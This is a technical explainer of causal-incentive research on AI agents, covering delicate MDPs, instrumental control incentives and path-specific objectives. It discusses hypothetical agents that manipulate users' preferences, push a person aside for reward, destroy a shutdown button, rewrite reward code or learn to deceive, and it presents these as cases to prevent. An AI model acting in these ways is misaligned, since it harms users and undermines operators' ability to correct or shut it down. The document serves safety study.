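The designers want diamonds, but the parameters start out reversed, rewarding rocks. If the agent visits another tile, which represents the user, the user corrects the parameters. An agent that maximizes its observed reward prefers to set both parameters to $+1$ and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, whereas the correct parameters would give $1 - 2 = -1$.

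In a delicate MDP, the two parameters are the delicate state, and the positions of the agent, rocks and diamonds are the robust state. There is no arrow $Z \to S$ because a rock does not move or become heavier when its value in the reward function changes. The parameters can affect later positions only through the agent's choices. Everitt and colleagues call a reward function with this property *private*. The agent still gains by changing the parameters because they affect the reward directly, through $Z \to R$.

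The assumption of privacy can fail. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent whose reward function others can inspect. Such an agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. The delicate state would then affect other people's behavior, which is part of the robust state, and the diagram would again need the arrow from the delicate state to the robust state. Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram includes this arrow, so it covers both cases.

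**Removing $Z \to R$ as well** means the delicate state can influence reward only through what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative about something else. Suppose the delicate state consists of a user's answers to questions about what they want, and the reward depends on what they really want, not on the answers. The agent gains nothing by getting a false answer, but it might still interrogate the user forcefully to get a true one, a danger that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. So removing both arrows does not guarantee that the agent will treat the delicate state well.

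Farquhar and colleagues also fit simpler and more detailed models into the framework. In 2016, Taylor proposed an agent that ignores its effects through a chosen channel, which they classify as a case with no robust state and, for the most part, only one decision. The channel is the whole state, so any effect through it must reach the reward directly. With no delicate state, the model is an ordinary MDP. A designer can also add structure within the delicate or robust state. In their recommender simulation, the robust state consists of users' loyalties and the sample of users who turn up, and the loyalties determine the probability of each sample.

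### When the agent sees only part of the state

The model so far assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which is unrealistic for variables such as a person's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues address this in a footnote by splitting each part of the state in two. The variables at step $t$ become $S^o_t$, $S^u_t$, $Z^o_t$ and $Z^u_t$, together with the action and the reward, where $o$ means observed and $u$ means unobserved. Any arrow that ran into $S_t$ now runs into both $S^o_t$ and $S^u_t$, and the same goes for $Z_t$. If each of the four variables can influence all four at the next step, the six arrows between consecutive steps become 20. The information links come only from the observed variables.

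Whether part of the state is delicate does not depend on whether the agent can observe it. A recommender might observe how often a user visits ($S^o$) and which topics the user has asked to see ($Z^o$), but not whether the user has also joined a rival site ($S^u$) or what the user privately believes ($Z^u$). To stop the agent from using the delicate state as a means, the designer has to block the routes through both $Z^o$ and $Z^u$. If the designer protects only the stated topics, the agent can still gain by changing the user's private beliefs.

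Partial observation also gives the agent a reason to remember the past. In a fully observed MDP, a policy can choose the action from the current state alone. Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent with a partial view may do better with a policy that uses its whole history of observations and actions:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

Suppose the site with the cats and pandas can see whether a user is present but not what the user thinks of pandas. Two users reach the third suggestion, one after clicking on two panda posts and the other after clicking on two cat posts. The site now observes the same state for both, but the first user is certain to click on a panda post and the second will click on one with probability 0.4. The site can tell them apart only by their histories. The designer can represent these histories in the diagram either by drawing information links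 from earlier steps or by including a record of past clicks in the observed robust state.

The designer needs more information than the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues note that when part of the state is hidden, the agent can no longer calculate an objective that leaves out effects through the delicate state. The designer still can, but only if the designer knows the hidden part. The designer of a simulation knows the users' opinions because they come from code the designer wrote. The designer of a real site would have to estimate them, and according to the source of the panda example, probably no one could build an accurate model of one user's opinions from that user's past clicks alone.

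## Wanting to control a variable and merely affecting it

If a diagram contains a path from an action through the delicate state to the reward, the agent may have a use for that state. Whether it does depends on the functions the arrows represent, so a designer needs a precise definition of "having a use for" a variable. Carey and colleagues gave one, which they called a "control incentive". Everitt and colleagues renamed it the *instrumental control incentive* (ICI), because the agent controls the variable as a tool for obtaining utility.

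### The instrumental control incentive

To judge whether an agent wants to control a variable, Carey and colleagues consider only the values that the variable would take under decisions open to the agent. The decision-theoretic concept of *value of control* is too broad for this purpose, because it applies whenever the agent would gain from being able to set the variable to any value it liked. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but it has no move that produces one, so this potential gain doesn't help predict how it will play.

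Let $D$ be the agent's decision and $\mathrm{pa}_D$ the decision context, meaning the values of everything the agent observes before deciding. The agent has an ICI on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are a context $\mathrm{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] .$$

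The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects. The left-hand side is the utility the agent would expect if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects.

In the lecture example, the lecturer's best choice is to teach in person, which gives a score of 80. If the lecturer taught in person but attendance were what it would be online, the score would be 65, so the lecturer has an ICI on attendance. The lecturer would cure everyone if possible, but has no ICI on illness because the decision doesn't affect it.

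*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of posts by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same test using an agent with two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the environment only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. There is an ICI on $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

The most important quantifier in the definition is "every optimal policy." Suppose someone builds a footbridge beside the blocked path to the ice cream, and crossing it also earns 10. An agent that takes the bridge gets 10 wherever the person is standing. One optimal policy therefore does not rely on the person's position, so by definition there is no ICI on that position. But barging is still optimal, and an agent trained in this environment may well learn to barge. The absence of an ICI shows only that an agent *can* do without the variable.

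The context only has to be possible. If there were no bridge and a person blocked the path one day in a hundred, that one day would be enough for an ICI.

The alternative decision can differ between optimal policies. Suppose a site can as easily make its users like cats as pandas, and then shows them whichever they have come to like. For the policy that makes users like pandas, the alternative that makes a difference is making them like cats, and vice versa.

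Later papers state the definition more loosely. Everitt and colleagues define an ICI for one fixed context and don't specify whether the inequality must hold for some $d$ or for all. Farquhar and colleagues repeat this form with $a$ in place of $d$.

Fixing the context first is harmless. If each context had an optimal policy with no use for $X$, then following the appropriate policy in each context would be an optimal policy with no use for $X$ anywhere.

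The missing quantifier on $d$ is more serious. "For all $d$" can't be right, because $d$ could be the decision the policy makes, and then the two sides are equal, so we have to read it as "for some $d$". Farquhar and colleagues also describe the definition as a test of whether utility could differ if the agent could set $X$ independently. Unless the agent can set $X$ only to the values $X_d$, this describes value of control, and the lecturer would have an incentive to control illness after all.

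### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a CID with a single decision *admits* an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U .$$

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model on that diagram has the incentive, where a model is a choice of functions and noise.

The criterion is *sound*, meaning that without such a path there can be no ICI, whatever the functions are. If no path runs from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d = X$ for every decision $d$, so the swap in the definition changes nothing. If no path runs from $X$ to any utility node, the swap may change $X$ but can't change utility. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ for every value of the noise, so the two expectations are equal.

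Whenever such a path exists, some model has an ICI, which makes the criterion *complete*. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing one. They let every variable be 0 or 1, make each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all the others to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the agent still chose 1 but $X$ took the value it would have had under the decision 0, that 0 would pass down the rest of the path and utility would be 0.

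A designer can therefore rule out an ICI on a variable when the path is missing, but the presence of a path shows only that an ICI is possible. Because the criterion is complete, no other rule based on the arrows alone could rule out ICIs on more variables. Ruling one out despite a path requires some information about the functions.

The criterion also does not show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The diagram looks the same whether an opinion is worth a thousandth of a click or a thousand clicks. And an ICI is often what the designers want, since the utility node lies at the end of its own path. A recommender with no ICI on clicks, for example, would have no reason to recommend anything.

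### Reducing many decisions to one

The theorem covers a single decision, but a delicate MDP has one at every step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore examine one action at a time and assume that all later actions come from the policy the agent currently expects to follow. The later decision nodes then become ordinary chance nodes, and their information links become ordinary causal arrows.

The general diagram for a delicate MDP contains the path $A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, so it admits an ICI on $Z_1$. It also contains $A_0 \to Z_1 \to A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, along which the agent changes the delicate state and then chooses its next action based on that state. Showing that $Z$ has no direct effect on $S$ or on the reward does not rule out this second path.

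If the reward function doesn't take $Z$ as an input, an action $A_t$ can create an ICI on $Z_{t+1}, \ldots, Z_{T-1}$. It can't create one on $Z_t$ or earlier values, because the agent can no longer change them, or on $Z_T$, because $Z_T$ comes too late to affect any reward.

Whether the incentive exists can depend on the assumed policy. In the two-post version of the cat and panda site, where everyone who sees a panda post becomes fond of pandas, suppose that fond users click on cats as often as other people do. Assume first that the site will match the second post to the user's opinion. Opening with a panda then earns $0.4 \times (1 + 1) = 0.8$ clicks, and opening with a cat earns 0.75. If the site opens with a panda but the user's opinion stays as it would be after a cat, with nothing else changed, it earns $0.4 \times (1 + 0.5) = 0.6$. This differs from 0.8, so there is an ICI on opinion.

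Now assume that the second post is always a cat. The best first post is also a cat, and the site earns 0.75 whatever the user thinks of pandas. There is no ICI, even though the users are the same people as before.

One can instead treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision made at the start. In their series of posts, Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only with a single agent, and that it no longer shows which of the agent's choices an incentive belongs to. Assuming fixed policies for the other decisions also has a drawback, since real policies adapt.

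One example is a pair of learning programs, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions and is trained to get good scores from the critic, which is trained to predict the real reward. The actor's action affects the environment, but no path runs from the environment to the actor's utility, which is the critic's score. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the environment by the single-decision criterion. In practice it behaves as if it had one, because training adjusts the critic's scores to match the rewards that the environment produces. A missing path rules out such behavior only if nothing outside the diagram adapts in this way.

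### Influence that is not a means

An agent may have no ICI on a variable and still change it every time it acts. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. A variable has an impact incentive if optimal behaviour influences it, whether the influence helps the agent get utility or is only a predictable side effect. Every variable with an ICI also has an impact incentive, so the graphical criterion for impact incentives admits more variables. The idea also appears in "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact", a rewritten and extended version of the 2021 paper.

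When there is no footbridge and the agent barges someone off the short path, it has an ICI. The agent reaches the ice cream in time *because* the person is in the river. If the person had somehow stayed on the path, barging would have earned the agent nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the influence is predictable but useless to the agent. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them. To keep the diagram simple, suppose too that the recommender gets a click for showing one interesting post and never serves this user again. Arrows run from the post to the click and to the user's opinions, but none runs from opinions to the click, so there is no ICI on opinions. Every optimal policy still radicalizes the user, so there is an impact incentive.

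A recommender that picks topics at random has no incentive of either kind, since nobody has optimized its choices for anything, but it can still influence users. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so their preferences drift even under a completely random policy. An accurate recommender makes them drift faster because it shows each user the same topic more often. Some of that extra drift is a side effect of good recommendations and would happen even if the agent gained nothing from it.

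### Formal accounts of intention

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent with no ICI on the delicate state as not *intending* to affect it, citing Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 account of intention. That account, which Ward and colleagues developed in 2024, uses a slightly different test. Carey restates the test as a comparison between the agent's optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some worse policy $\pi'$.

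Suppose $X$ were certain to turn out as it does under $\pi^*$, whatever the agent did. If $\pi'$ would then be at least as good as $\pi^*$ actually is, the effect on $X$ was what made $\pi^*$ worth choosing. Carey calls this *additive* intent, and adds a reverse test for *subtractive* intent, which asks whether $\pi^*$ would lose its whole advantage if $X$ turned out as it does under $\pi'$:

$$\text{additive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}], \qquad \text{subtractive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}] .$$

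When it takes several variables together to pass a test, Carey's definition picks out a smallest set that does so.

An ICI and an intention can come apart. In the lecture example, the recording was worth 5 points. Here are the scores again, next to a version in which it is worth 20:

| | Recording worth 5 | Recording worth 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 80 | 80 |
| Online | 70 | 85 |
| Best choice | in person | online |
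| In person, with online attendance | 65 | 65 |
| Online, with in-person attendance | 85 | 100 |

When the recording is worth 5 points, the lecturer teaches in person and has both kinds of intent with respect to attendance. A full room would have made the online lecture worth 85, more than the 80 the lecturer gets. An emptier room would have reduced the value of the in-person lecture to 65, less than the 70 available online.

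When the recording is worth 20, the lecturer goes online and loses 30 students. There is still an ICI on attendance, because in-person attendance would raise the score from 85 to 100, and the definition requires only a *different* utility. But neither test detects an intention, because the lecturer merely accepts the lower attendance to get the recording.

Farquhar and colleagues' rule requires only an incentive and an actual influence, so it implies that the lecturer empties the room on purpose, which seems wrong. The rule can also miss an intention. An agent that barges although it could have used the footbridge has no ICI on the person's position, as shown above, so the rule does not count the barging as intentional. But if the person had stayed on the path, barging would have been no better than taking the long way round, so the agent has subtractive intent. The rule misses this because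 an intention depends on what this particular agent did, while an ICI depends on what all optimal policies have in common.

A designer can still rule out both intention and an ICI if the diagram has no path from the decision through $Z$ to utility, because Carey proves that the two have the same graphical criterion. Farquhar and colleagues' claim that their agent doesn't intend to affect the delicate state therefore holds, because their objective (the subject of the next section) removes that path.

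The ICI is more practical for predicting what training will produce. Carey's definition of intent assumes that the model represents the agent's beliefs, and it is often unclear what a trained program believes. An ICI concerns the environment in which the agent's policy is optimal, and designers can examine that environment without looking inside the program.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

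Many moral philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. On this view, a pilot who bombs civilians to break a country's morale does something worse than one who bombs a weapons factory knowing that the blast will kill people nearby. A delicate MDP includes half of this doctrine, since it allows the agent to change the delicate state but not to benefit from the change.

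It is practical to draw the line between wanting to control a variable and merely affecting it. Almost any recommendation changes someone's tastes a little, so a recommender forbidden to influence tastes could recommend almost nothing. Drawing the line here also doesn't require anyone to rank tastes.

A better argument, which might persuade even a sceptic about double effect, is that an agent has a reason to overcome resistance to a harmful change only if the change serves its goal. Suppose a user shrugs off the first radicalizing article. An agent that needs the user's opinion to change will gain by trying more articles until one works. An agent that only wants a click on an interesting post has no reason to do this. Harm that serves as a means therefore tends to grow with the agent's abilities, whereas the agent doesn't direct those abilities towards producing a side effect.

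A side effect can be as certain and as large as an intended effect. In the radicalization example, every optimal policy does the damage, and the user is harmed just as much as if the agent had a use for it. The doctrine of double effect, in its usual form, excuses a side effect only if the harm is proportionate to the good, so the pilot may not destroy a town to hit one small workshop. The definition of an ICI includes no such test. An ICI on a delicate variable is a good reason for alarm, but its absence doesn't make the agent's behaviour acceptable. For that, Farquhar and colleagues also require stability, and Carey regards it as an open question when delicate variables withstand unintentional influence.

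The distinction also depends on how finely the modeller divides up events, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of closeness. The agent on its way to the ice cream needs the path to be clear, but it doesn't need the person to be in the river. A modeller could use one variable for whether the path is clear and another for whether the person is in the water, with a separate arrow from the action to each. Only the path variable would then affect the reward, so the person being in the water would be a side effect with no ICI on it. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by making the person's position a single delicate variable with two values, on the path or in the river, so the agent cannot clear the path without changing the delicate state.

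## Rewarding only the effects that bypass the delicate state

A designer usually can't stop the delicate state from affecting the reward, but can choose how to score each action during training. If the score counts only the action's effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate state, an agent trained to maximize that score gains nothing by changing the delicate state.

### Ignoring effects through one channel

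Jessica Taylor formalized an early version of this idea, which she credits to Chris Olah, in the 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel to ignore and $C$ the outcome, which has utility $U(C)$. For example, $C$ might be the reward an AI receives and $B$ the source code of the program that calculates it. The AI should try to get more reward but get no credit for rewriting the code.

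Taylor lets the agent draw its action from a probability distribution $d$, and compares $d$ with each alternative distribution $d'$ by calculating

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C)], \qquad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)) .$$

The action $A$, drawn from $d$, affects only the channel, while the action $A'$, drawn from $d'$, affects the outcome in every other way. The distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ gives a higher value than $d$ itself.

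In Taylor's example, an AI makes paperclips and its operators have a shutdown button, which they press if it makes ten. The channel $B$ is whether anyone presses the button:

| Action | Button pressed? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

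No single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and in that state making ten paperclips would have been better. If it always makes ten paperclips, the operators press the button, and in that state shutting down would have been better.

The only optimal distribution mixes shutting down and making paperclips. If the AI makes paperclips with probability $p$, the operators press the button with probability $p$, so shutting down scores $10p$ and making paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. These scores are equal when $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, at 5 each. Destroying the button then scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the AI has no reason to do either.

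However, the AI actually gets a utility of 0, because nobody has pressed the button when it shuts down, and the operators press the button when it makes paperclips. A commenter on the post gives a simpler example of the same problem. The AI outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees and copies the output, and the AI earns 1 if the two outputs differ, so it can never earn anything. But under Taylor's definition the optimal choice is to toss a fair coin, which scores $\tfrac{1}{2}$ because the formula treats the opponent's output as a separate toss.

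In the copying game this mistake doesn't lower the reward, since every output earns 0. In the paperclip game, the AI could have earned 9 by destroying the button, which is what its designers wanted to prevent. An agent that ignores a channel will misjudge how much reward it can get whenever the channel affects that reward, and the designers have to accept this.

A reply to Taylor, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests using a separate default distribution to determine the channel. The agent optimizes its own distribution without changing the default. This avoids a self-consistent mixture, but the agent still fails in the copying game. If the default output is 0, the agent calculates that outputting 1 will earn 1, outputs 1, and earns nothing when the opponent copies it.

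One commenter objects that a default distribution may have little to do with what the AI really does. If the default is to act at random, and nobody ever presses the button on an AI that acts at random, the AI will be confident that the button is unpressed and won't check it.

Another objection, made three years later, is that the reply's formula *conditions* on the state of the button, as if the AI had observed it. The AI could then buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to press the button if the ticket loses. Given that nobody has pressed the button, the ticket must have won, so buying it looks like an excellent plan. Taylor's formula uses $do(B)$ instead. Setting the button to "unpressed" by intervention gives the AI no evidence about the lottery, so buying the ticket no longer looks attractive. Farquhar and colleagues combine the fixed default with the intervention.

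### Effects along chosen paths

The general method comes from research on causation. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* explains a path-specific effect roughly as the difference a cause would make if its influence travelled along only one path. For example, pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis, so birth control pills lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, but they also raise it by producing a chemical in the blood. Their effect through pregnancy is a reduction in risk, even if their total effect is an increase.

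Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two ways of removing a path. Suppose a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. If a doctor fixes everyone's aspirin at some positive dose, the drug helps this patient. Pearl calls this a controlled effect. If the doctor instead holds aspirin at the level the patient would have taken without the drug, which is zero, the drug does nothing. Pearl calls this a natural effect. Farquhar and colleagues use natural effects, so they can hold tastes at a different value for each user.

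Holding a variable fixed is not always enough to isolate a path. Suppose $X$ affects $V$ and $W$, $V$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$, and we want only the effect along $X \to V \to W \to Y$. (Pearl's example has other letters.) We can't hold $V$ or $W$ constant, because the effect has to pass through both. Pearl's solution is to modify arrows instead of variables. When $X$ changes from a reference value $\bar{x}$ to $x$, the three equations become

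$$V = f_V(x), \qquad W = f_W(V, \bar{x}), \qquad Y = f_Y(V_{\bar{x}}, W) ,$$

with the noise terms left out for brevity. The equation for $W$ uses the new value of $V$, while the equation for $Y$ uses the value that $V$ would have had under $\bar{x}$.

In general, one chooses a set of arrows $G'$ to keep. Each variable's function then takes current values along the kept arrows and reference values along the others:

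$$\bar{f}_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, \varepsilon; G') = f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}_i(G'),\, \overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i,\, \varepsilon\big) .$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i(G')$ are the parents of variable $i$ whose arrows remain, and $\overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i$ are the values that its other parents would have had under $\bar{x}$. The $G'$-specific effect of $x$ on $Y$, written $\mathrm{SE}_{G'}(x, \bar{x}; Y, \varepsilon)$, is the value of $Y$ in this modified model when $X = x$, minus its value when $X = \bar{x}$. A "cut" arrow therefore still carries a value, but one that does not depend on the choice of $x$.

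### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues use this effect as the score for an agent's action. Their path-specific objective (PSO, Definition 5.1) for an action $A_t$ requires the designer to choose a set of arrows $G'$, a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions and a default action $\bar{a}$. The score of action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,a}^{G',\bar{a}}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar{a}; \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar{a}}} .$$

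In a delicate MDP, the method cuts every arrow from an action or a robust state into the delicate state, $A_k \to Z_{k+1}$ and $S_k \to Z_{k+1}$, for all $k \geq t$. It keeps the arrows from the delicate state to the next delicate state, the robust state and the reward.

Proposition 1 makes two claims about this choice. The first is that the remaining diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. The second is that the objective has a simple form:

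$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,a}^{G',\bar{a}}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\bar{a}}(\varepsilon) .$$

The first term is the return from taking action $a$ while the delicate state follows $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$, the course it would have taken under the default action. The second term is the return from the default action. It doesn't depend on $a$, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest, and Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a constant.

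The first claim follows from tracing the arrows backwards. In the full diagram, each $Z_{k+1}$ has arrows from $Z_k$, $S_k$ and $A_k$. Without the arrows from $S_k$ and $A_k$, the only way back from a later delicate state is through earlier ones to $Z_t$, which the agent observes before it acts. So no path leads from $A_t$ to any later delicate state. Fixing $\pi$ leaves a single decision, so the criterion of Everitt and colleagues applies and rules out the incentive. Removing the arrows also breaks the path through the agent's next action, $A_0 \to Z_1 \to A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$.

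The second claim requires working out what each variable does in the modified model.

1. The cut arrows into $Z_{t+1}$ carry the default action and the current robust state, so $Z_{t+1}$ takes its default value.
2. $Z_{t+2}$ depends on $Z_{t+1}$, which is at its default, and on the action and robust state at step $t+1$, whose cut arrows carry default values too. It therefore also takes its default value, and the same argument applies at every later step.
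3. Every other variable, including the agent's later actions, responds to the real choice $a$ but receives the default delicate state as an input. Adding up the rewards gives the first term of the formula.
4. If $a = \bar{a}$, nothing in the model has changed, so the return is the ordinary return from the default action. Subtracting it gives the path-specific effect.

An agent's incentives depend on the environment in which its policy is optimal. An agent that maximizes the PSO in the real environment is, by construction, maximizing ordinary return in the modified one. Its incentives are therefore those shown in the modified diagram, which has none on $Z$.

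In the example of the site with cats and pandas, suppose the delicate state evolves as it would if the site showed only cats, so users stay indifferent to pandas. Each panda post then gets a click from 40% of the users still present, and five panda posts score $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \cdots + 0.4^5$, or about 0.66. Five cat posts still score about 0.97. Under the ordinary objective, the panda posts scored 2.0 and the cat posts 0.97, so the panda posts' entire advantage came from changing users' opinions.

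**The trained policy may still change $Z$**, as Farquhar and colleagues state. They remove the arrows only when calculating the score, and the agent acts in an environment that still has them. If the most interesting article also radicalizes its readers, an agent trained on the PSO will still show it to get the immediate click.

The agent also has no incentive to improve the delicate state. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses this for an AI that a person may ask to shut down. Carey and Everitt call Taylor's proposal "causal indifference" and classify it as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the AI's first decision to the person's request. The AI prepares for both possible requests without trying to influence which one it gets. It therefore avoids creating other agents that would keep running after a request to stop. But it has no incentive to give the person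 the information they need to make the right request.

### The ice cream and the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues test the objective in the ice cream environment, where the person's position is the delicate state and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
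| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The person starts on the path. As before, an ordinary agent barges and earns 10, which a penalty of 11 for barging would reduce to $-1$. Farquhar and colleagues use the penalized return as an "oracle" measure of what the designers really want, and assume it isn't available for training.

The PSO is calculated as if the person stays in their current position. If that position is "on the path", the short path earns nothing. Barging earns nothing either, and the short path still earns nothing afterwards because the calculation keeps the person there. The best achievable score is 1, from the long path. The agent's actual return and oracle return are also 1.

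| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Path-specific score | Oracle return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| PSO | takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The low ordinary return is intended, since the reward function leaves out something that the designers care about.

The payoffs in the table don't penalize delay, so barging first and then taking the long path would also score 1. The PSO therefore leaves the agent indifferent between doing this and taking the long path directly. Any discounting or per-step penalty would break the tie in favor of going directly, because barging first takes extra time. Farquhar and colleagues report that their agent always takes the long path.

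If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The calculation starts afresh at each decision and cuts only the arrows from the *current* action onwards. Once the agent observes that the person is in the river, the calculation holds the person's position fixed there, so the short path scores 10 and the long path scores 1. Avoiding the short path wouldn't help the person. An agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate state without having had any reason to cause them.

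The agent responds the same way to its own accidents. In a second version of the experiment, it has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes barges by mistake and then deliberately takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues report average returns of 1.43 (ordinary) and 0.9 (oracle). The difference of 0.53 suggests that the agent barges in about one episode in twenty, since each barge lowers the oracle return by 11. They point out that an agent that never took the short path would have a lower oracle return, because it would be penalized for the accident without benefiting from it.

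How much an agent can still learn depends on which paths from its decision to its utility remain after the cut. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the PSO to two small games in which one player, $S$, sends a report to another, $T$. (Here $S$ is a player, not a robust state.) To stop $S$ from learning to deceive, the experimenters cut the arrow from $S$'s decision to $T$'s. In one game, a war game, $S$ still gets some utility directly from its own decision, which is enough for it to learn the honest policy. In the other, any policy is optimal and the agents learn nothing, as one would expect if $S$'s report could affect its utility only through $T$'s response.

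### Why experiments can't measure the objective

In the ice cream example, the designers know exactly how everything works. A company with real users would have to estimate the objective from data, and in general no experiment can provide that data.

Pearl used the aspirin example to explain why natural effects are hard to measure. To find the drug's natural effect, you would need to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken if untreated, which would mean testing the same patient twice. He found conditions under which you can still estimate the *average* effect, but left open which path-specific effects have this property. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) answered that question. An effect is identifiable from experiments if the results of all possible experiments together determine its value.

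Suppose all noise terms are independent. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is then *not* identifiable if and only if there is a variable $W$, other than $X$, with all of the following:

- a kept path from $X$ to $W$;
- a kept path from $W$ to $Y$;
- a removed path from $W$ to $Y$.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it has to behave as if $X$ had its new value along one path and its old value along the other. Farquhar and colleagues state this criterion backwards, saying the effect is unidentifiable when there is *no* such variable, but their example fits the correct version.

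The example is $S_1$, the robust state one step after the action. The path $A_0 \to S_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ remains, but the path $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ is cut because the arrow from $S_1$ to $Z_2$ is removed. The next robust state, $S_2$, therefore depends on the value of $S_1$ under the real action, while the next delicate state, $Z_2$, depends on the value $S_1$ would have had under the default. The calculation requires knowing how often each pair of these values occurs together, but we can observe only one value from each pair in an experiment.

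Avin and colleagues prove the result by constructing two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about these pairs. Their numbers also work for a recommender. Suppose a site has three equally common types of user, which it can't tell apart, and can show either its default post or a new one. Here are two possible worlds:

| Type of user | World 1, default post | World 1, new post | World 2, default post | World 2, new post |
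| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | leaves | returns | returns | returns |
| Second | returns | leaves | returns | leaves |
| Third | returns | leaves | leaves | leaves |

In both worlds, two thirds of users return after the default post and one third after the new one, so an experiment comparing the posts gives the same results.

Now suppose that users who return keep visiting and pick up the site's tastes. Later, a user clicks only if they are both still visiting and have those tastes. When the designer scores the new post with the PSO, a user counts as still visiting if they return after the new post, but as having the site's tastes only if they would have returned after the default post. In World 1, no type of user meets both conditions, so the score is 0. In World 2, the first type does, so the score is $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The default post scores $\tfrac{2}{3}$ in both worlds.

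Finally, suppose the new post gets an immediate click from half of all users, whatever their type, and the default post gets none. The new post's total is then 0.5 in World 1 and about 0.83 in World 2, compared with about 0.67 for the default post. The PSO therefore favours the default post in World 1 and the new post in World 2, and no experiment can show the designer which world the site is in.

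The problem arises here because a click requires both conditions. If visiting and tastes each added a fixed amount to the expected number of clicks, the averages would be enough. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their rule for effects with a recanting witness.

One-step effects are also an exception, because every cut arrow then starts at the decision itself. The lecture example is of this kind. To find the average score for an online lecture with in-person attendance, one can measure how attendance varies when lectures are in person, and separately measure test scores for online lectures at each level of attendance. With independent noise, the answer is

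$$\mathbb{E}\big[T_{l, A_{\bar{l}}}\big] = \sum_{a} \mathbb{E}[T_{l,a}]\; P(A_{\bar{l}} = a) .$$

Each factor on the right comes from an experiment that could be run. Attendance takes the same in-person value wherever it appears.

Medical researchers have used this exception to choose treatments. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) considers HIV patients whose treatment affects their health both directly and through how faithfully they take it. The paper looks for the treatment policy that would be best if adherence responded to a reference treatment instead of the real one. Farquhar and colleagues describe this work as limited to a single time step, but the paper includes a version with any number of stages, although it says some of its generalizations are known only for a single stage. The method cuts only arrows that start at a treatment.

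A designer of a delicate MDP could do the same by cutting the arrows from actions to the delicate state and keeping the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state. But the agent could still gain by influencing the delicate state indirectly, as with the site that suggests people to follow.

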